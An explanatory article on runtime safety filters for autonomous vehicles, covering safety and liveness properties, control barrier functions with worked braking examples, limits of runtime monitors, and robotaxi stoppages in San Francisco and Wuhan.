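# Safety and progress in runtime filters for autonomous vehicles

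## What is a runtime filter, and what do safety and liveness mean?

A runtime filter, or safety filter, is a component of an automated vehicle that checks each command from the driving software while the vehicle runs and changes any that would break a safety constraint, such as "never touch another road user". Its theory comes from control engineering, which describes how physical systems move in response to commands, and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about everything a program can do. Computer scientists call the requirement that nothing bad ever happens "safety" and the requirement that something good eventually happens "liveness". A filter normally enforces only safety, which a vehicle can satisfy without ever leaving its parking space.

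In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A runtime filter on board detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce the general technique. In a driverless car, the filter supervises software instead of a human pilot.

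### The loop, from sensors to brakes

Cameras, lidar and radar measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to estimate the state: the position, speed and heading of the car and of anything nearby. The nominal controller, the software that drives the car toward its destination, uses this estimate to propose a command, such as an acceleration and a steering rate, or a short trajectory for the next few seconds. The filter receives the estimate and the proposed command. If the command is acceptable, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it sends either a corrected command or one from a fallback controller, a simple, trusted routine that often just brakes the car to a stop. The motor, brakes and steering carry out the command they receive, the car moves, and the sensors measure again.

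*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that tests each proposed command, a fallback policy, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when a proposal fails the test. The guarantee rests on a kind of induction. Suppose the car starts in a state from which the fallback policy can keep it safe indefinitely. The filter lets through only proposals that lead to another such state, and when a proposal fails, the fallback policy supplies a command that passes. An acceptable command therefore exists at every cycle, whatever the nominal controller proposes.

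The fallback matters a good deal for progress because the last resort is to stop the vehicle. *CESAR* (2023), a method for computing which commands are safe, follows the usual understanding that a fallback controller drives only temporarily, to bring the system into a state where it can safely come to a full stop. A review of the field, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), distinguishes filters that preserve the task, correcting commands while the trip continues, from fail-safe supervision that ends it. Fail-safe supervision takes over after a severe sensor or mechanical failure, for example, and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state required when an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip.

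### Why engineers want a filter around learned software

Much of today's driving software consists of neural networks, which nobody can check in every situation they may encounter. Civil aviation sets the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at a probability of one in a billion, and Hobbs and colleagues note that learned controllers are often too complex for any rigorous guarantee. Engineers can instead verify a filter, which ignores comfort, routes and journey times. Verifying the filter gets no harder as the nominal controller grows, and it need not be repeated when that controller's software is updated. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter raises confidence in the whole system but does not remove the need for some confidence in the nominal controller.

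Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses a related design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories produced by the generative driving model. One reason is that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, "still hallucinate", as Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, but it is itself AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning. That fits poorly with the textbook argument for trusting a filter, which is that it is simple enough to prove correct. A learned checker may work very well, but someone must also establish that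 it is reliable.

### Changing a command only when necessary

A filter that rejected every command to move would be safe but useless. Designers therefore aim for *least restrictive* filtering. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines the ideal filter as one that intervenes only when no safe trajectory would remain after the nominal command.

The most direct way to build a runtime filter is as a switch. The nominal controller drives until the car reaches the edge of the region from which it can still be kept safe, and then the fallback takes over. In principle, this interferes as little as possible. But Wang and colleagues warn that in practice, if the nominal controller keeps pushing towards the edge, the switch flips back and forth and the car moves erratically. The alternative is to correct commands gradually as the car nears the edge, which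 gives smoother motion but means intervening earlier.

Many filters also fall short of the ideal because they check whether a predefined fallback would still work and ignore whether the nominal plan would. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that, as a result, these filters often modify commands while the system is operating safely. For example, a car may have a safe path around a stopped lorry, but if its only fallback is to brake in a straight line, the filter will slow the car so that braking alone would still prevent a collision.

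### Safety properties and liveness properties

Proving anything about safety or progress requires precise definitions of both. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms computer scientists still use. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. These generalise two older questions about ordinary programs, whether a program can stop with a wrong answer and whether it stops at all. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that the definitions were informal at first, that he made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984, and that a rigorous definition of liveness followed a year later.

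Alpern and Schneider (1985) took that later step in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a run ends, its last state repeats forever) and a property as the set of executions that meet a requirement. The definitions are as follows.

- A property is a *safety property* if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the damage.
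- A property is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies the property.

"The car never hits a pedestrian" is a safety property. If the car hits one, the violation happens at a specific moment, and good driving afterwards cannot undo it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. However long the car has stood at the kerb, an observer cannot say that it has violated this property, because it might still set off.

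In the definition of liveness, "some continuation" can be any sequence of states, including one that the vehicle could never physically produce. "The car eventually arrives" is therefore a liveness property even for a car with a dead battery. The classification depends only on the requirement, while whether a particular car can meet it depends on the car, the traffic and the filter.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, let P be the set of executions in which a passenger arrives without a collision. The proof first takes the smallest safety property that contains P, which here is "no collision before arrival". This property includes every execution in P, but also trips that go on forever with neither a collision nor an arrival, because no finite stretch of such a trip rules out a collision-free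 arrival later. The proof then takes the liveness property that admits every execution except those in the safety property but outside P. Here it excludes only those endless trips, so the intersection of the two properties is P.

To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of waypoints still ahead.

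### Always, eventually, and always eventually

In 1977 Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science as a compact way to write such requirements. *Always* p means that p holds now and at every later moment. *Eventually* p means that p holds now or at some later moment. "Always the gap to the car in front exceeds zero" is a safety property, and "eventually the car is at the airport" is a liveness property. The combination *always eventually* p means that p holds infinitely often. It can describe the task of a vehicle with no final destination, such as a shuttle that must keep returning to each of its stops.

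A vehicle can fail to progress while standing still or while moving. In a *deadlock*, one or more vehicles stay stopped although their tasks are unfinished. For example, four cars arrive together at a four-way stop, and each waits for the car on its right. In a *livelock*, a vehicle keeps moving but never gets nearer its goal. This happens when two cars meet in a narrow lane and keep swerving to the same side at the same time, or when a car circles a block because it keeps rejecting the turn it needs. A monitor that checks only for zero speed will miss both of these livelocks.

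Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property. This makes sense for a computer program, because a deadlock is visible in a single state, in which every process is waiting for another and no step is possible. They class freedom from starvation, the guarantee that a process makes progress infinitely often, as liveness. *Timed Multiset Rewriting and the Verification of Time-Sensitive Distributed Systems* also lists freedom from livelock as a liveness property, for delivery drones among other systems. Deadlock is harder to recognise on a road, because a car waiting for a gap and a car that will wait for ever look the same at any one moment. An operator who wants to tell them apart has to pick a waiting time after which to raise the alarm.

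### Progress with a deadline

A practical requirement usually includes a time limit, such as "reach the next waypoint within 30 seconds", because passengers will not wait forever. This *bounded progress* is formally a safety property, although it looks like a stricter form of liveness. If the car has not reached the waypoint after 30 seconds, no later driving can undo the violation. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) explains that a deadline has this effect because time moves forward whatever the system does. A requirement that a response come "eventually" is classical liveness, while a requirement that it come within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety. A requirement with a deadline cannot belong to both classes, since the only property that is both safety and liveness is the trivial one that every execution satisfies.

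Control engineers use the words more loosely. In *Filtering for Liveness*, van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026) study the requirement that a system may leave a given set of states but must return within a time T. For every moment t, there must be a later moment t′, with t′ − t ≤ T, at which the state lies in the set. This is "always eventually" with a deadline, and under the 1985 definitions it is a safety property. They still call it a form of liveness, and the term *liveness filter*, for a filter that protects the ability to return in time, follows this usage.

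A finite driving log can show that a car failed to reach a waypoint "within 30 seconds", but not that it will never reach it "eventually". An engineer can also add a clock to the state, reset it at each waypoint, and treat "the clock reads at most 30 seconds" as one more constraint alongside "no collision". A parked car would then violate the constraint. The constraints of an ordinary safety filter concern distances and speeds and include no such clock. Some include a minimum speed, which is a weaker remedy because a car on a public road could satisfy it by circling the block all day. In the race-track example of Wang and colleagues, a small model car must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, so standing still counts as a failure.

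### Invariant sets

A filter examines one command at a time, but it must keep the car safe indefinitely. It does this with an *invariant set*, a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside. If no state in the set involves a collision, then keeping the car in the set in every cycle ensures that it never collides.

The filter needs a *safe set* containing only states from which the car can stop before the wall. This set is smaller than the set of all states in which the car is not touching anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. A faster car needs more distance to stop, so in the race-track example the safe region shrinks inward from the track boundary as the speed rises.

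Nagumo's theorem lets us check only a set's edge, rather than every possible trajectory, to show that the set can be made invariant. Suppose a smooth function h of the state is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, with a nonzero slope at the edge. Then the system can remain in the set if and only if, at every point on the edge, some command that the car's brakes, motor and steering can deliver keeps h from decreasing.

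### The standard filter, with one command worked out

A *control barrier function* (CBF) extends this condition from the edge to the whole set, so that the car begins to slow before it gets there. At each cycle the standard CBF filter solves a small problem:

> choose the command u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u is the command the filter sends and u_nom is the command the nominal controller proposed. The filter minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖², the squared distance between them, so it makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraint. The barrier function h measures how far the state is from the edge of the safe set, and dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command u. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive number that the engineer picks. As a result, h may fall quickly well inside the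 set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge, which is Nagumo's condition again. For vehicles whose motion depends linearly on the command, the problem is a quadratic program, which an onboard computer can solve in real time.

Take a car that drives straight at a wall at v = 15 metres per second, with the wall d = 50 metres ahead. Its brakes can deliver b = 5 m/s², and the engineer wants a margin of 2.5 metres. The stopping distance is v²/(2b) = 22.5 metres, so a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

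> h = d − v²/(2b) − 2.5 = 50 − 22.5 − 2.5 = 25 metres

The command u is an acceleration, negative for braking. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance changes at the rate vu/b, so dh/dt = −v − vu/b = −15 − 3u. With γ = 0.3 per second, the constraint is −15 − 3u ≥ −7.5, which simplifies to u ≤ −2.5. If the nominal controller outputs u_nom = 0, which holds the speed constant, it violates the constraint. The filter replaces this command with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint, u = −2.5 m/s², which is half of full braking. If the nominal controller had output u_nom = −3 m/s², the filter would not have changed it.

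The same calculation at other distances, always at 15 metres per second and with u_nom = 0, shows how the CBF filter differs from a switch that applies full braking at the edge of the same safe set.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration the CBF constraint allows | CBF filter sends | Switching filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | +2.5 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 75 m | 50 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
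| 50 m | 25 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 25 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A larger γ postpones the correction and brings the CBF filter closer to the switch. The arithmetic is easy because h is already given. Wang and colleagues stress that finding a valid barrier function is the hard part, and that no universal formula exists. This h works because full braking (u = −5) makes dh/dt zero, which always satisfies the constraint.

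If the nominal controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter makes the car approach more and more slowly until it is practically at rest, 2.5 metres from the wall. The constraint holds for as long as the car stays there. If the destination is on the far side of the wall, the car has settled at an *undesired equilibrium*, a resting point that the filter has added to the system and that is not the goal.

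## Why does a proof of safety not show that the vehicle will move?

A safety proof for a runtime filter shows that certain states, such as a collision, never occur. A car that stands still also avoids those states, so the proof holds whether or not the car moves.

### A proof that also fits a parked car

A car on a straight road is at position p = 0 and drives at v = 10 m/s towards an obstacle at d = 30 metres. Its brakes deliver b = 5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of v²/(2b) = 10 metres. The passenger wants to get out at 25 metres. The filter enforces the rule

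> v²/(2b) ≤ d − p

The margin is m = d − p − v²/(2b). It plays the same role as h in the earlier wall example, and it starts at 30 − 0 − 10 = 20 metres. The filter passes on a proposed acceleration u if the margin at the end of the cycle would be zero or more. Otherwise it applies full braking, and keeps the brakes on once the car has stopped.

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle at speed is an induction over the cycles.

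1. The margin is not negative at the start.
2. If the margin is not negative at the start of a cycle, it is not negative during that cycle or at its end. The margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b). The car does not reverse and cannot brake harder than b, so this rate is never positive, and the margin is smallest at the end of the cycle. When the filter passes a command, it has already checked that end value. When the filter brakes, u = −b, the rate is zero, and the margin stays as it was.
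3. A margin of zero or more means that d − p ≥ v²/(2b) ≥ 0. The car therefore never gets past the obstacle, and if it touches it at all, it does so at zero speed.

If a routine that always brakes replaces the driving software, the proof holds unchanged and the car stops at 10 metres. If the car instead starts at rest and its software never commands acceleration, the proof still holds unchanged and the car stays at zero.

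| Driving software | Where the car ends up | Lowest margin | Hits the obstacle? | Reaches 25 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 10 m/s for 15 metres, then brakes fully | At rest at 25 m | 5 m | No | Yes |
| Brakes fully from the start | At rest at 10 m | 20 m | No | No |
| Never starts | At rest at 0 m | 30 m | No | No |
| Brakes at a rate of half its current speed (u = −v/2) | Creeps towards 20 m for ever | Just over 10 m | No | No |

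The premises of the proof are true of all four cars, but three of the cars never reach p = 25 metres, so no argument from those premises alone can prove that the car arrives. Adding the premise "the car never quite stops" would not help, because the car in the last row never quite stops and still does not arrive.

The safety proof holds whatever the nominal controller proposes, including staying put, so it does not show that the vehicle will move. Proving progress also requires assuming at least that the nominal controller keeps proposing forward motion and that the way to the goal is, or will become, clear.

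Fred Schneider explains in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that ruling out more executions never invalidates a safety property, even if every execution is ruled out. An engineer who makes a filter more cautious after a near miss can therefore keep the old safety proof, but the proof does not show whether the extra caution has left the car unable to pull out of a side street.

Requiring liveness as well as safety does not ensure that a vehicle will move if liveness is defined too weakly. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues first call a set of driving rules live if the cars can follow it, with some tolerance for small deviations, but they point out that rules under which no car ever moves would meet this definition. They suggest requiring that every car eventually gets past every point on the road, however distant. They also suggest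 requiring that there are always later periods in which all the cars are moving, since otherwise rules that move only one car at a time would count as live. They add that no formal procedure can determine the right list of such conditions, which has to come from experience or simulation.

### Why safety proofs end with a stopped car

In the example, standing still is merely compatible with the proof. Many filter proofs go further and use a standstill as a building block.

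The reason is that a filter can calculate only a few seconds ahead, while its guarantee has to cover all later time. A fallback that brakes to a stop bridges the gap. Once the car is standing it can go on standing, so a plan of a few seconds that ends in a standstill covers the whole future. In ordinary driving the car never carries out the braking part, because a new plan replaces the old one in the next cycle. But the trajectory in the proof ends with a parked vehicle, and if every later proposal fails the check, the real car ends up parked as well. (A fixed-wing aircraft cannot park in mid-air. Its proof would have to end in something like a holding circle, which brings it no nearer its destination either.)

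*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) proves safety for many vehicles at once, on roads with merges and junctions. Its lemma that one step of the traffic causes no collision starts from a single vehicle and relies on that vehicle being able to stop before whatever is in front of it.

Even rules for following a moving car have two stationary cars at the end of the calculation. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published the best-known set in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In the formalisation by Roohi and colleagues, a rear car at speed v_r behind a front car at speed v_f needs a gap of at least

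> ρv_r + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The formula assumes a bad case, in which the rear car keeps accelerating at rate a for a response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min until it stops. The front car brakes as hard as b_max until it stops. If both cars are driving at 10 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap has to be 10 + 1 + 14.4 − 6.25, or about 19 metres. The formula has no term for starting to move again.

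Roohi and colleagues found that the omission could matter. As they read the 2017 rules, a rear car that has braked to a full stop in a dangerous situation is never allowed to move forward again. They reject this as too restrictive for any real road and drop it from their own version. A more generous reading would lift the ban as soon as the gap is safe again. Either way, the safety proof could not have exposed the problem, because a car that never moves again still keeps its distance from the car in front.

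### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A filter can change every command, which raises the question of whether it can also force the car to its goal. Computer security researchers have studied the closely related question of which requirements a monitor can enforce on a program that it watches and interrupts.

Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it just before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has access only to the current execution, so whether an execution satisfies the policy must depend on that execution alone. The monitor also has no information about future steps, so it must halt a program whose behaviour so far is unacceptable, even if later steps might have corrected it. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that a policy meeting these conditions is a safety property, so monitors limited to halting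 programs can enforce only safety properties. "The car eventually reaches 25 metres" does not meet the conditions. Every trip begins with the car somewhere else, so a monitor that halted all trips that had not yet arrived would halt every trip at the start.

Schneider gives the example of a shop. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Similarly, a filter could bar a driverless taxi with a passenger on board from every road that leads away from the destination, and the taxi could still stay at the kerb.

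A vehicle filter replaces a bad command instead of switching the software off. According to Schneider, a monitor that may also let the program continue with an acceptable step can enforce the same set of policies as one that can only stop the program. A car needs the replacement anyway, because it would keep rolling if the filter cut off its commands at 10 m/s. To stop the car from that speed, the filter has to send braking commands for two seconds.

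In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that monitors can enforce some liveness properties if they may suppress a program's actions and insert others. For example, a policy may require a program that takes any action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions but lets the program continue as if they had been carried out. When the program performs the audit, the monitor releases the whole sequence. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect.

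The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which everything so far is acceptable, so the monitor can release the actions in batches at those points. A reasonable requirement can fall outside this class. Suppose a shuttle bus must eventually let off every passenger who boards, and it always picks up a new passenger before the previous one leaves. Every passenger arrives, but after the first boarding the bus is never empty. A monitor that waited for the bus to be empty before releasing any actions would wait forever. They make the same point with a program that must eventually close the resources it opens.

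This extra power is of little use to a car for two reasons. First, the method requires that doing nothing be acceptable. It enforces the policy "a program that does anything must eventually audit", and a parked car satisfies the equivalent policy for vehicles, "a car that sets off must eventually arrive". Second, a filter cannot hold back driving commands and release them later. Ligatti and colleagues exclude actions that depend on an outside response, such as an email whose answer determines the next step, and actions whose effect depends on when they happen. Steering and braking have both features, since the next steering command depends on what the cameras record after the last one, and a brake command is useless if it comes five seconds late.

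A closer match for a vehicle filter comes from the study of reactive systems, programs that read inputs and produce outputs in an endless cycle. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, rule out halting, delaying, inserting and suppressing. For each output it receives, their enforcer must immediately send exactly one output, edited only if necessary, and cannot take it back later. A vehicle filter works the same way. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, similarly require a "shield" for hardware designs to correct outputs without delay and as little as possible. The enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues handles only safety properties.

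A recent enforcer for adaptive cruise control can intervene in more ways but has the same limit. In an example from *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026), a car drives at 10 m/s, 95 metres behind another that holds about 14 m/s. Without the enforcer, a faulty controller keeps commanding acceleration until the gap falls below the required 10 metres. The enforcer delays the first acceleration command by 0.29 seconds, until the gap is large enough. It then inserts a command to hold the speed at 5.22 seconds, suppresses another acceleration command at 9 seconds, and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds.

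The enforcer delays, inserts and suppresses actions only to protect the gap. Sarwar and colleagues prove that enforcement is possible if and only if, in every acceptable state, some available action leads to another acceptable state. This condition does not require progress, so a stationary car on an empty road can meet it forever by doing nothing.

These theorems show that a filter cannot enforce progress by stopping the car or holding back commands, but they don't rule out every other kind of filter. Ligatti and colleagues mention a special case in which a monitor can determine the only acceptable way for an execution to continue. The monitor can then ignore the program and carry out the remaining actions itself. A filter could do something similar if it has a safe route to the goal and can drive it, but not if its only fallback is braking.

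### What a deadline changes

A requirement with a deadline is formally a safety property, so adding a time limit seems an easy way to let a monitor check progress. Suppose the car in the example must reach 25 metres within 10 seconds.

A monitor can report that the car will miss its deadline before the deadline has passed. If the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it needs at least 5.1 seconds from a standstill to reach 25 metres while remaining able to stop before the obstacle. If the deadline is 10 seconds and the car is still parked after 5, it can no longer get there in time.

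A monitor can report that a car has failed to move in time, but the report does not make the car move. A halting monitor can respond only by stopping the system, and here stopping is itself the violation. Schneider discusses this case as Real-Time Availability, a policy under which nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The policy is a safety property, but no halting monitor can enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the policy counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, a halting monitor can enforce it, but only because a halted program takes no more steps. A vehicle requirement can have the same flaw. A parked car never violates "Reach the next stop before the odometer has added 500 metres", so the limit has to be in seconds.

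Basin, Jugé and colleagues formalize this difference in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. On a road, a filter can prevent its own car from accelerating, but the actions it can only observe include the passing of time and everything other people do, such as double-parking a van.

To meet the deadline, the filter needs a command that sets the car moving, and the road has to allow it. If the obstacle is at 20 metres instead of 30, no command satisfies both the deadline and the ban on collisions. The filter must give one of them priority, presumably the ban, so it can guarantee arrival on time only if the road is clear. Proofs of progress make such conditions explicit. *Rules of the Road* (2020), for example, assumes in one step of its proof that the vehicles in the way will always eventually move forward.

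### Is stopping always the safe choice?

One can accept all of this and still think that a vehicle's failure to move is only an inconvenience. On this view, a filter should stop the car whenever it cannot verify that continuing is safe, because a stopped car may be late but harms nobody.

The example supports this view only because nothing is behind the car. Suppose a lorry follows 10 metres behind, also at 10 m/s, and the car brakes fully, stopping after 10 metres. The lorry's driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so the lorry needs 22.5 metres to stop. It has only 20, and hits the car at about 4.5 m/s. The margin to the obstacle in front stayed constant throughout. The proof was correct and the filter behaved as proved, but the rule it enforced covered only the obstacle ahead.

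Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on assumptions about other road users. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a design in which a learned component and a safety layer exchange information, assumes that all obstacles are static. Its guarantee still applies when obstacles move away from the car, as on a highway with separate carriageways, because this leaves more room to stop. The paper leaves crossing or hostile traffic as an open problem. RSS limits how hard the front car may brake in a dangerous situation and makes the rear car responsible for keeping enough distance. But as Roohi and colleagues describe it, RSS guarantees only that a car that follows the rules will not be to blame for an accident, though it may still be in one. For example, the passenger in the car could get whiplash if the lorry driver was following too closely.

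A stop can also cause harm without a collision. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that behaviour motivated by safety can increase the risk to society when it impedes emergency vehicles. They observe that current safety terminology was not designed primarily for this kind of loss and propose new definitions of the core terms. Driverless cars have blocked emergency vehicles during stoppages on public roads.

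These cases refute the claim that stopping is always safe, but the fault lies in the safety specification, which omits a bad event. Engineers can add the event, for instance by limiting how hard the car may brake when something follows closely, or by forbidding it to stand still in a lane of moving traffic. Such repairs have drawbacks. If the car in the example may brake at only 3 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 10 to almost 17 metres, so the filter has to intervene earlier.

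A car could avoid every event on a complete list of bad events by staying in a parking bay, so meeting the safety constraints does not ensure that it moves. Progress does not make up for a gap in the list either, since a car can be damaged on the way and still reach its destination. A single stop may involve both faults. If a driverless taxi halts across the exit of a fire station and stays there, it blocks the fire engine and its passenger never arrives. Keeping the exit clear requires a new safety constraint, but the taxi could meet that constraint by rolling forward ten metres and parking there for good. A liveness requirement is therefore also needed to ensure that the passenger arrives.

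## What has happened when driverless vehicles stopped and stayed stopped?

Between December 2025 and July 2026, large numbers of driverless taxis stopped on three occasions, twice in San Francisco and once in Wuhan, China. In Austin, Texas, a single driverless taxi delayed an ambulance on its way to a shooting. In the best-documented case, some of the cars were waiting for a remote worker to answer a question. None of the public accounts establishes that a runtime filter stopped a car, but few describe the software in enough detail to rule it out. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how a lasting stop disrupts a city, but poor evidence of how often filters cause one.

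A driverless car can stay stopped in a junction for at least five reasons, and an onlooker cannot tell which one applies.

| Kind of stop | Why the car stays still | What gets it moving |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's veto | Every proposed command to move fails the safety check | A different proposal, or a change in the surroundings |
| Fallback after a fault | A sensor, computer or network fault has ended the trip | A repair, a restart or a tow |
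| Wait for remote assistance | The car has asked a person at a distance to answer a question or confirm its plan | The answer |
| Blocked traffic | Something is physically in the way | A clear road |
| Empty battery | The motor has no power | A charger or a tow truck |

The remedy depends on why the car stopped. A better filter would not help a car with an empty battery. One kind of stop can also lead to another. A car that waits for an answer blocks the car behind it, and a car stuck in a jam for hours may run down its battery.

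### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's driverless taxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

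Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published in the days after the power cut, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes a car asks remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and waits until somebody answers. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. The staff, about 70 people according to The Voice of San Francisco, took longer to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

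So these cars were waiting for remote assistance. Waymo mentions no time limit after which a car would stop waiting and do something else, such as pull over. It also doesn't say which part of the software sends the request, so the filing doesn't show that the onboard layer that verifies Waymo's trajectories had rejected a command. A car that never moved again would have complied with the waiting rule, just as it would comply with a pure safety constraint.

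The wait does not account for all 1,593 stops. Waymo notes that the count also includes cars in congested merges or behind another stationary vehicle, and it gives no breakdown. The evening's backlog also cannot have caused at least one stop, which happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and had to move it so that other units could get in.

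Two more emergency crews encountered stationary Waymo cars later that day. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came across one on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Near Grant Avenue, another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher trying to have the car removed was still on hold with Waymo's hotline ten minutes after the first call. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. Waymo cars also blocked the city's public transport in seven reported incidents, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

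The city found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers some of its figures serious undercounts because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. It also says it cannot fully separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, which on its own caused a large number of emergency calls.

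Waymo reports that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, somebody had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 such retrievals. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car, but the city's records show at least four. A car that blocked a street for 40 minutes and then drove on would count towards the 96%, which makes that figure less reassuring.

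Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that pictures from the evening showed some robotaxis blocking others, so freeing one might have required freeing another first.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, in its words "out of an abundance of caution", and has since changed the procedure. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert.

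### Wuhan: a fault across the fleet

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026) that at least 100 cars were involved. Some had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers were trapped for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune.

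The police reported no injuries. The journalist Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentioned online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped cars. The danger was the same as with the lorry in the earlier example, but here it lasted for as long as the cars stood in the lane.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and were still investigating on 1 April. According to the trade site EVMagz, Apollo Go's customer service told local media that the problem had to do with the network; Baidu had not yet published an official explanation. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) reports that the authorities thought the cars had probably carried out a "minimal risk" response. If both reports are right, a network fault triggered that response in each car, and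 the response worked as designed, but neither report is a confirmed finding.

When more than a hundred cars in different places stop on the same evening, they probably have a common cause, such as a server or network problem. That many filters are unlikely to reject commands at once because of separate traffic situations. But a bad map or software update could make every filter in a fleet reject every command, so the timing alone does not rule out a veto.

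### After the fireworks

On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes, and the resulting gridlock trapped shuttle buses.

Press accounts of a San Francisco traffic jam involving Waymo robotaxis differ on whether the jam or the dead batteries came first. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that cars ran out of charge and stopped in the road, causing an hours-long jam. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), which relays a report by NBC News, reports that heavy traffic and unplanned road closures drained the batteries of some cars, which then needed towing.

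The second order seems more likely. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars were already struggling with the growing traffic and crowds before the fireworks began. Empty batteries also explain only part of the stoppage, since The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens of cars stalled and several of them ran out of charge.

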